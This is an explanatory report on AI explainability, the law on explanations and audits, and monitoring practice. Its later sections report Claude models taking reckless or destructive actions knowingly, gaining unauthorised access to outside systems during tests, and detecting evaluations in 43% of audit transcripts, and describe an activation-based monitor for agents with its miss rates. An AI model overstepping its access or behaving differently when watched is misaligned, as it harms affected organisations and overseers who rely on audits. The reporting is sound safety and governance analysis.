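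Confidential computing, the basis for the attestation described in the previous section, ranks 23rd for promise. It ties for seventh on importance, but promise also takes tractability into account, and its tractability score is lower. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for areas like this one. A government with $100 million to spend would be wrong to dismiss it because it ranks 23rd.

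### How fragile are the ranks?

One person can move explainability a long way. Its mean tractability is below 4, so at least one of the seven raters must have given it 3 or less. If that person had given it two points more, the total would have been 26 instead of 24:

4 × 26/7 ≈ 14.86, which ranks 31st.

At least one rater must also have given it 4 or 5. If that person had given two points less, the total would have been 22:

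4 × 22/7 ≈ 12.57, which ranks 48th.

So explainability could rank anywhere from 31st to 48th, depending on one rater's answer to one question. The ranks are this sensitive because scores in the middle of the list are close together, with the areas currently ranked 31st to 48th all scoring between 12.76 and 14.63.

The same exercise has less effect on the areas at either end of the interpretability group. If one rater took two points off the tractability of validating interpretability methods, that area would fall from 13th to 18th. If one rater added two points to the tractability of feature and circuit analysis, it would rise from 60th to 52nd. Even with both changes, the two areas would be 34 places apart. It is reasonable to conclude that this group of experts preferred validation to feature and circuit analysis, but the one-place difference between explainability and its neighbour is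 too small to interpret.

Changing individual answers shows how sensitive the ranks are to the people who replied, but not what the other 462 invited experts think. Respondents also rated their own fields and may have been too generous. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this. If interpretability researchers are more modest about their field than evaluation researchers are about theirs, that explains some of the difference between the two categories.

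### Audits have no rank

The ranking of 76 areas omits auditing mechanisms, the area closest to much of the previous section, because too few people rated it. This area covered automated auditing tools, secure access to sensitive data, and systems that log a model's behaviour over time. To be ranked, an area needed at least three ratings for importance and three for tractability, and 29 of the 105 areas fell short. These included every area under fairness, ethics and privacy, and the other three areas in the accountability category, one of which was identifying which model produced a text.

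While the survey was open, O'Brien's team invited 45 more specialists in the categories with few responses, but still did not get enough ratings. Among the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and only 7% in public policy or governance, so the sample probably included few experts on auditing. The survey is not evidence that experts consider auditing unimportant, but a funder who worked down the list of 76 would never come across it.

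### Opacity as a worry

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each up to three topics. About 140 answers (3.8%) fell under "black box", a topic that included explainability, interpretability and transparency. One respondent worried that researchers "still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI".

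| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Performance, including false answers | 4.0% |
| Black box | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% |

Two smaller, closely related topics are whether experts really understand AI systems (1.6% of answers) and secrecy about how developers build and use models (0.6%). Together, the three topics account for at most 6% of answers, and less if any answers covered more than one.

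With 3,718 answers, chance would shift a share of 3.8% by only about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. The figure is therefore much more precise than any rank in the expert ratings, provided that the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Its meaning is less clear because respondents could choose only one worry, so people who considered opacity their second-biggest concern count the same as people who never think about it.

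The question also asked about harms, while explanation and verification are mostly ways to prevent them. A researcher who answers "bias" may want explanations that reveal when a lender's model penalises people for where they live. In an answer that the team filed under uncritical use, one researcher complained of "blind use of AI, without understanding of its limitations", which is at least partly about poor explanation. A researcher who fears false answers may want better ways to check them, but the list has no topic for claims that nobody can verify. The 3.8% is a fair estimate of how many researchers name opacity itself as the problem, but it leaves out any who want something done about opacity and named a different harm.

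Two other results relate indirectly to verifiability. Most of the researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which could give outsiders access to the weights, though the survey did not define "open source". Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Holding anyone responsible for a model is hard if nobody can check it, but the question did not cover who should do the checking or how.

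### Explanation or accuracy?

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers which of four statements about explaining AI decisions came closest to their own opinion. The statements concern the trade-off between a system's accuracy and an explanation of its decisions, and came from a British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). On average, researchers were less concerned about explanation than the British public, which is one of the main findings in the first report on the survey of researchers, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

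The public's most common choice, at 31%, was that humans should make the decisions and explain them. NatCen found the same share two years later, and older people were more likely to choose this answer. It is odd to count this answer as support for explainable AI, since it mostly rejects letting AI decide.

The gap between researchers and the public may come partly from their views on AI in general, since people who expect little good from AI have little reason to give up an explanation for a more accurate model. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in an official survey. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

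Researchers may also differ in how they understand the question, which assumes that a more explainable system is less accurate. As an earlier section showed, the difference in accuracy is often negligible for tabular data such as loan applications, and large language models have no simple, readable equivalent. A researcher who works on credit scoring and one who works on chatbots could therefore choose different statements while agreeing about every particular system.

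The comparison is also rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries while the public sample was British, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences between researchers in the UK and elsewhere. More than three quarters of the researchers worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey may be less informative about the companies that decide how much of a product to explain.

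In NatCen's survey, 61% said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could get information about how it reached a decision, and 65% said the same about being able to appeal to a human. Neither option involved giving up accuracy. For a refused loan applicant, the two go together because knowing the reason for the refusal makes an appeal much easier to argue.

### The odds for 2028

In the 2023 survey, 912 people estimated how likely it was that users of AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% gave this better than even odds. Knowing the "true reasons" is a high standard, similar to faithfulness.

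O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey's design because it assumes that researchers' expertise lets them predict the future, and because asking for probabilities reveals little about how they understand a risk. The objection is strongest for questions about human extinction. A question about explanations five years ahead is closer to what AI researchers know, though their field has changed faster than many of them expected. The researchers made these forecasts before models that write long chains of thought became common. These models give users much more to read, but in tests in 2026 they still did not mention hints that had changed their answers, so the majority's pessimism looks reasonable so far.

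A forecast of whether a problem will be solved doesn't show how high a priority the respondent thinks it should be. Someone who gives the problem a 10% chance of being solved might conclude that it needs far more money or that the money would be wasted, and the survey had no question to distinguish these views.

### Could a funder use these answers?

None of these surveys asked researchers to divide a fixed budget among research topics, which would be the most direct way to find out what they would prioritise. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their funding for AI, but by field of application, such as healthcare, education and the military. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing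 artificial general intelligence directly. The members' choice shows some appetite for caution, but not whether they would achieve it through explanations, tests or proofs.

The ratings by O'Brien and colleagues are the most useful evidence for a funder, because they are at least tied to a specific sum of money and a deadline. They support spending on better evaluations and on validating interpretability methods. They are too fragile to justify cutting funding for explainability because it ranked 40th. A funder would need to ask different people about audits.

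These answers are also ageing. Raters judged the tractability of formal verification before AI systems began writing enormous machine-checked proofs in days, and they might now expect more from $10 million. That money would still not settle what to prove about a general assistant, so their ratings might change only slightly. None of the respondents were chosen because they use explanation tools at work. A later section covers the priorities of people who do, and why the tools in use differ from what researchers say they want.

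## What explanations and audits does the law require?

In the EU and the US, applicants refused credit by a computer already have a right to the real reasons, but they usually have no way to check them. For the most powerful AI models, the laws in force require developers to publish documents. Illinois is the first US state to also require annual outside audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

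Some rules require an organisation to explain a decision to the person affected, some require it to make a system understandable to whoever operates it, and some require a developer to let an outsider check it.

| Rule | Who is informed | Status in December 2026 | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Person affected | In force | A true account in plain words |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Uncertain | A useful reason |
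| US Regulation B | Refused applicant | In force | The actual main reasons |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Operator | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Understandable output and documents |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Financial institution and its supervisor | Starts May 2027 | Documents and internal reviews |
| California's SB 53 | Public and state | In force | Documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public and state | Starts January 2027 | Documents |
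| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditor, public and state | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Documents and a check of compliance |
| White House accord | Company's board | Signed, voluntary | An outside check of safety controls |

None of them requires a faithful account of a model's internal computation.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a refusal of credit. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

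The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave the customer information that suggested very good credit standing and described certain socio-demographic data as equally weighted. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this account was false. Its expert thought the customer should receive the formula, the value assigned for each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after the assessment.

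The Court ruled that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" excludes what ISO/IEC call a justification, which need not have affected the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not remove this duty, so a bank that uses a neural network has the same duty as one that uses a scorecard.

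The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can produce even for an opaque model. A chart of SHAP values would not reliably give the customer this information. The explanation therefore has to be faithful to how the model behaves, which is easier to achieve than being faithful to how it computes.

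The ruling gives customers less help with verification. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for the customer to check its accuracy, and the Court did not require this. Customers can check that their own personal data are correct, and Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it disclosed. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority may therefore be able to compare an explanation with the formula behind it, but the customer often has no way to check it.

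This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in its earlier SCHUFA ruling that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the right probably doesn't apply.

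Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to cover more of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could satisfy this by explaining that the officer had two grounds for refusal, an AI score and three missed payments. The article sets no test for whether the stated elements are the ones that mattered, so it requires a useful explanation more clearly than it requires a faithful one. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

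#### Which EU dates moved?

Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For many systems built into products such as medical devices, the duties start in 2028.

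The postponement's effect on Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties but originally had the same August 2026 start date. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies. A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed chapter, which contains the classification rules, takes effect. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems", which favours the bank. For now, an applicant who can rely on the GDPR has a much safer claim under it than under Article 86.

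### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require US lenders to notify a refused applicant, normally within 30 days, and either give the main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered. A lender can't omit a main reason, even if it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of a car counted heavily against a car loan, the letter has to mention it. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even though it doesn't tell the applicant how many years would have been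 enough. The counterfactual that the EU court suggested would be more useful to someone applying again.

Even "the main reasons" can be ambiguous. The commentary accepts more than one method for finding them in a scorecard. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets these points:

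| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 14 |

The applicant's shortfalls against those who barely passed are 5 for income, 12 for payment history and 3 for length of residence, so a letter with two reasons would name payment history and income. Against all applicants, the shortfalls are 10 for income, 8 for payment history and 9 for length of residence, so the letter would name income and length of residence. Changing only the comparison group moves payment history from the largest shortfall to the smallest. SHAP values can change with the reference group in the same way.

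A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method to find the reasons. The commentary also allows methods that produce results substantially similar to those of the two methods above, but it sets no test of faithfulness for a model without points. The lender could better support its stated reasons if it also changed each named factor and confirmed that the score moved.

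### Making a system understandable to its operator

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it, such as a bank that buys credit scores, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the human oversight it needs and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

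To comply, the vendor might tell loan officers what a score of 65 means, how often applicants with that score default, and that the model is unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history. The instructions must describe features of the system that help explain an output only where applicable, so Article 13 does not require an attribution or a counterfactual for every score. A thorough manual would not be enough if officers still couldn't interpret the scores, but the article doesn't require a faithful account of how the model reached each one. Article 13 is among the postponed duties, so no vendor has to comply with it yet, but the amended Act's new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

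Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats an AI system in Guideline E-23 as one more model whose errors could harm a bank or insurer. The institution has to keep a list of its models, including those it buys from vendors, rate the risk of each, have someone independent of the developers review them, and monitor them in use. How much explanation a model needs depends on its purpose and risk. A bank might accept an opaque model for sorting customer emails but require much better explanations for one that sets loan limits, and it should be able to justify the difference to the supervisor.

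In effect, the guideline requires documents and reasoned judgement. It does not prescribe an explanation method or give customers a right to see the results. The new version applies from 1 May 2027 to all federally regulated financial institutions. Until then, a narrower 2017 version applies to those that take deposits.

### Letting an outsider check the developer

New York City already requires outside audits of a narrow kind. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This demands statistics about outcomes and no account of the model. (A later section covers how well employers comply.)

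The state laws on frontier AI (the most powerful general models) concern catastrophes rather than individual decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as following one template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a typical vendor of credit scores is outside all three.

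California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires an audit, so outsiders can check a developer's documents against each other but have no right to check them against the model.

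Illinois adds an audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028. The details below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the same basic duty from the signed law.

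- **Independence:** the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
- **Access:** the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents. The developer may ban copying and note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises.
- **Report:** it states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes important deviations, assesses internal controls in detail and explains the audit's method.
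- **Publication:** within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's section on frontier frameworks, but the developer writes its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that scores above 20% on a test of bioweapons knowledge. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and kept its promise, but does not have to decide whether 20% is a safe limit. In engineering terms, the auditor verifies compliance with the framework but does not have to validate the framework itself. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

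The list of materials doesn't mention weights or activations, so whether an auditor can demand white-box access depends on how people interpret "reasonably necessary". Readers of the redacted report will know that somebody checked the company's claims, but they can't repeat the check. The law requires documents and an outside opinion on compliance, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

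#### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

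1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the auditor is supposed to check whether a company's controls work. That matters more than whether the company follows its own framework, which is what the Illinois auditor checks, because a company can follow its framework perfectly while its controls fail. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and the reports go to the company's own board.

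The companies later agreed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment on board oversight is weaker, since the companies only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

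Avani Desai sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance services, has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but Stan also points out that the timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined any models.

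## Which explanation tools are used in practice?

Developers mostly use feature attributions such as SHAP, usually to study data and models rather than to inform the public. Anthropic also examines a new model's activations as part of its safety assessment. People affected by a system's decisions see much less of this output, although applicants refused credit in the US do receive reasons.

### A survey of 34 users

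Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Feature attribution was by far the most common type. Twenty-four of the projects (70.6%) used it, in 16 variants. Only four people (11.8%) had analysed a model's internal mechanisms.

Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Ease of implementation or good documentation influenced 52.9% of them and popularity 47.1%, while only 29.4% cited rigorous research and testing. To check the explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, 35.3% used a quantitative measure and 11.8% ran a user study. Another 23.5%, or eight people, either assumed that the explanations were faithful or did not test them. Five of these eight believed the explanations were correct because they matched their own expectations.

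Matching expectations is a poor reason to trust an explanation, since a false but plausible one would match them too. In the earlier newsgroup example, LIME was useful because it contradicted expectations, revealing that the classifier relied on words like "Posting". Comparing explanations with expert knowledge has the same weakness unless someone also tests the explanations against the model.

Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied, with 44.1% saying the methods helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, because people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In this survey, 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so some of them may have been wrong about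 how much the explanations helped.

The team separately analysed responses from nine people who had used only interpretable models, and seven of them reported significant help. This group is too small for a firm comparison, but its members did not have to worry about whether a separate explanation matched the model.

The survey is more informative about research than about business, because 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only six in industry. When asked who the explanations were for, 61.8% of respondents named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% named experts in other fields and 29.4% named non-experts. Only three respondents were trying to comply with regulations.

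### What happens inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that involved people who work on AI in industry. In studies from before 2022, participants often knew little about open-source toolkits for explaining models or testing their fairness. Since 2023, studies have found people using such toolkits in their daily work, including AIX360, IBM's collection of explanation methods. Explanation work has also become more formal. For example, practitioners in Germany described explicit requirements from regulators, clients and their companies' own risk and ethics policies.

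Developers increasingly customise SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight the features and outputs that matter most to their audience. This can make an explanation much easier to use, but it can also make it misleading. Suppose SHAP attributes −12 points of a credit score to the applicant's postcode and −5 to missed payments, but the bank shows its loan officers only the factors they normally discuss. If the postcode is not one of them, the officers will blame the missed payments, even though the postcode lowered the score more.

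The obstacles are mostly about people and budgets:

- **Training:** more than 120 of the studies found that even people whose job includes this work often lack the necessary expertise. In one, data scientists trusted charts from interpretability tools that they did not fully understand, and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found similar mistakes.
- **Priority:** more than 120 studies mentioned that companies put other AI development first. Some practitioners feared that their evaluations had become a box-ticking exercise.
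- **Fit:** more than 100 found that the available tools and guidelines were too general for the product, industry or stage of development at hand.
- **Communication:** technical staff struggled to present SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance staff.

Customers can change these priorities. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explanations gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for them.

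About two thirds of the 161 studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence of what practitioners do and find difficult, but weak evidence of whether the explanations improved any product. Interviews with a few dozen people also can't show what share of companies use a given tool. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

### From a credit application to a letter

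US law requires lenders to give refused credit applicants the reasons, at least on request. A lender that uses a scorecard adds up the applicant's points and refuses the application if the total is below the pass mark. The refusal letter names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The applicant in the previous section's example scored 35 points and, compared with people who barely passed, fell short mainly on payment history and income.

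The letter does not change the decision, but the applicant can act on it. If the payment history contains somebody else's missed payments, the applicant can have the record corrected and apply again. Suppose the pass mark is 55 and the correction adds 12 points, for a total of 47. A pay raise then adds 5 points, for a total of 52, and the lender refuses again. The applicant has fixed both of the stated reasons but is still 3 points short because of length of residence, which the letter left out. The letter correctly listed the two largest shortfalls but did not include how much improvement would be enough.

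If the lender uses a neural network, the applicant receives the same kind of letter and cannot tell from it which post-hoc method the lender used to find the reasons or whether anyone has tested that method.

### Engineering diagrams without reasons

Some industrial tools give their users no explanation. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten engineers from industries such as aerospace, car manufacturing and medical devices. All had used AI tools that turn written requirements into diagrams of a planned system, and three had since stopped. The tools saved a lot of time on first drafts, but nine of the ten engineers complained that they could not see the reasons behind the results.

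One engineer in the medical device industry described a requirement for the system to pause. The tool left the pause out of its design and did not explain why. In a car project, a diagram left out some interactions between the braking system and the central controller, and the tool gave no warning.

Engineers therefore have to do the tracing themselves. They compare each diagram with the written requirements, follow anything that looks wrong back to the source text, and sometimes discuss it with specialists in a formal review. The corrected diagram then goes into the design. Some teams spent weeks on these checks, which used up part of the time the AI had saved. One engineer's team doesn't show AI-generated diagrams to anyone outside the company because it can't explain them.

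The engineers wanted tools that trace each part of a diagram to its source. Fok and Weld expect explanations to improve decisions when they help people check the answer, as such links would. But a link from each part of a diagram to a requirement would not expose a missing pause, because a missing part has no link to follow. To help engineers find omissions, the tool would also have to list the requirements without links. If 197 of 200 requirements had links, an engineer could start with the other three.

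Shah and colleagues recruited their participants through LinkedIn, so their interviews show that the problem exists in several industries but not how common it is. The people who will drive the car or depend on the medical device do not see the diagram or the checks.

### Reading activations before release

AI developers publish system cards, which are reports on their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analysis, which examines the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The company then used a gradient-based method to identify the features that affected what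 the model did.

Analyses like this can reveal what behavioural tests miss. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is useful to the developer because clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding, but would help less if the model already represents the action as wrong.

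Anthropic also uses activations to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, which the model may not mention in its reasoning text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

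The company acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 5% of the others. If it suspects a test in 43% of audit transcripts, the audit finds misbehaviour in

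0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 5% ≈ 3.3%

of them. In real use, where it might never suspect a test, the rate would be 5%. If suspicion made no difference to how often the model misbehaved, the audit's figure would need no correction. The 43% alone does not show which of these is closer to the truth.

It is also hard to tell how much these readings influence a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour that conflict with what the company intends) that nobody has noticed. One of its four grounds for this is the alignment assessment, which combines interpretability with tests of behaviour. The others include experience with earlier models and an analysis of the training process.

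In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to a finding from the models' activations.

### Reading transcripts after an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in those transcripts.

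The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

The first scan looked for traces of actions, which remain in a transcript whether or not the model's reasoning text is faithful. The scan could also be run on every transcript, whereas a natural language autoencoder would take too much compute.

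Anyone who relies on reasoning text also needs to know that it contains no hidden information. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview therefore includes a test meant to rule out encoded content that a human or AI reader could miss.

It is harder to establish how widely developers use probes and features in live products. When Anthropic's own staff use Claude, automated monitors review the activity afterwards and classifiers can block actions. Neither job requires reading activations, since the text and commands can be enough. Customers of the newest commercial models can usually read a summary of the model's reasoning, but not the results of probes or feature analysis.

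OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that four outside organisations will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from within. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability.

### A monitor for AI agents at Barclays

Banks want to know what an AI agent is about to do before it places a trade or writes to a client. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, propose a monitor that reads the agent's activations just before each action. The two work at the British bank Barclays and tested the method on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. It has four steps:

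1. At several layers, the monitor averages the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action.
2. Sparse autoencoders turn these averages into features.
3. One probe estimates whether the task requires an outside tool, such as a search for market data. Another rates the next tool action as low, medium or high risk.
4. Depending on the results, the system allows the action, sends it to a person for review, runs it in an isolated environment or blocks it.

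The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, when about half of the steps required a tool. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS skipped 343 tool calls that it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of them. However, in the main GPT-OSS test, the probe also raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that required no tool, so reviewers would have to deal with many false alarms.

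The risk probe's accuracy of 90.3% for GPT-OSS looks better than it is. The table shows its ratings of 987 tool actions:

| Actual risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 |

Because 876 of the actions were low-risk, a monitor that rated every action low would have been right 88.8% of the time but caught none of the high-risk ones. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk actions but rated 17 as low, so a bank could not rely on it alone to stop dangerous actions.

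Probes on the raw activations were more accurate than these feature-based ones on the main test data, and Google DeepMind had found much the same for harmful requests. Tatsat and Shater still prefer features because a reviewer can see what contributed to a warning. How much that helps depends on the features' labels. The top features for the risk probe on Gemma concerned passwords and logins, which a reviewer could act on. But the researchers had assigned risk levels by keyword and counted authentication as high-risk, so the probe may have learned their labelling rule rather than anything more general about danger. The leading features for the tool probe had labels such as "numbers and numerical data", which a reviewer would learn very little from.

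The researchers also removed the ten most important features on ten steps with GPT-OSS, and the probe's verdict changed on four of those steps. This shows that the features affect the monitor but, as Tatsat and Shater point out, not that they cause the agent's decisions.

All of these tests used benchmark data, not the bank's live agents. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026), a report in the trade publication Risk.net, calls the system a "research setup". If the bank deployed it, the warnings would go to the staff who supervise the agents, and a client whose instruction the monitor had blocked might notice only a delay.

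## What do AI audits check in practice?

Most AI audits measure a system's outputs against a narrow standard. Few examine how the organisation behind the system makes decisions, and often nobody is required to change anything after a bad result. The best-measured case is New York City's law on hiring software, and few employers have published an audit under it. Outsiders have mostly had brief access to the most capable AI models, on terms set by the developer.

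### One audit from claim to remedy

Suppose an employer in New York City uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. The city's law, Local Law 144, requires a bias audit every year, which goes like this:

1. **Claim:** the employer says that the software treats men and women alike. (The law also covers race and ethnicity.)
2. **Standard:** the law prescribes a measure called the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. It sets no pass mark, but US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.
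3. **Access:** the auditor gets records of past applicants and the software's decisions about them. The software and its training data usually stay with the vendor.
4. **Tests:** of 100 men, 50 advanced, and of 100 women, 40 did. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4.
5. **Finding:** the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is just high enough.
6. **Publication:** the employer posts a summary on its website.
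7. **Remedy:** the law requires none, even if the ratio is 0.3, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The figures in the fourth step are an illustration from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The ratio is less certain than it looks if some applicants did not state their sex. Suppose 20 applicants did not, and ten of them advanced. If those ten were all men and the other ten all women, then 60 of 110 men and 40 of 110 women advanced, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If the ten who advanced were all women and the other ten all men, the ratio is 1. *Auditing the Audits* shows that the ratios for software in published audits could often fall below 0.8 once one allows for missing data.

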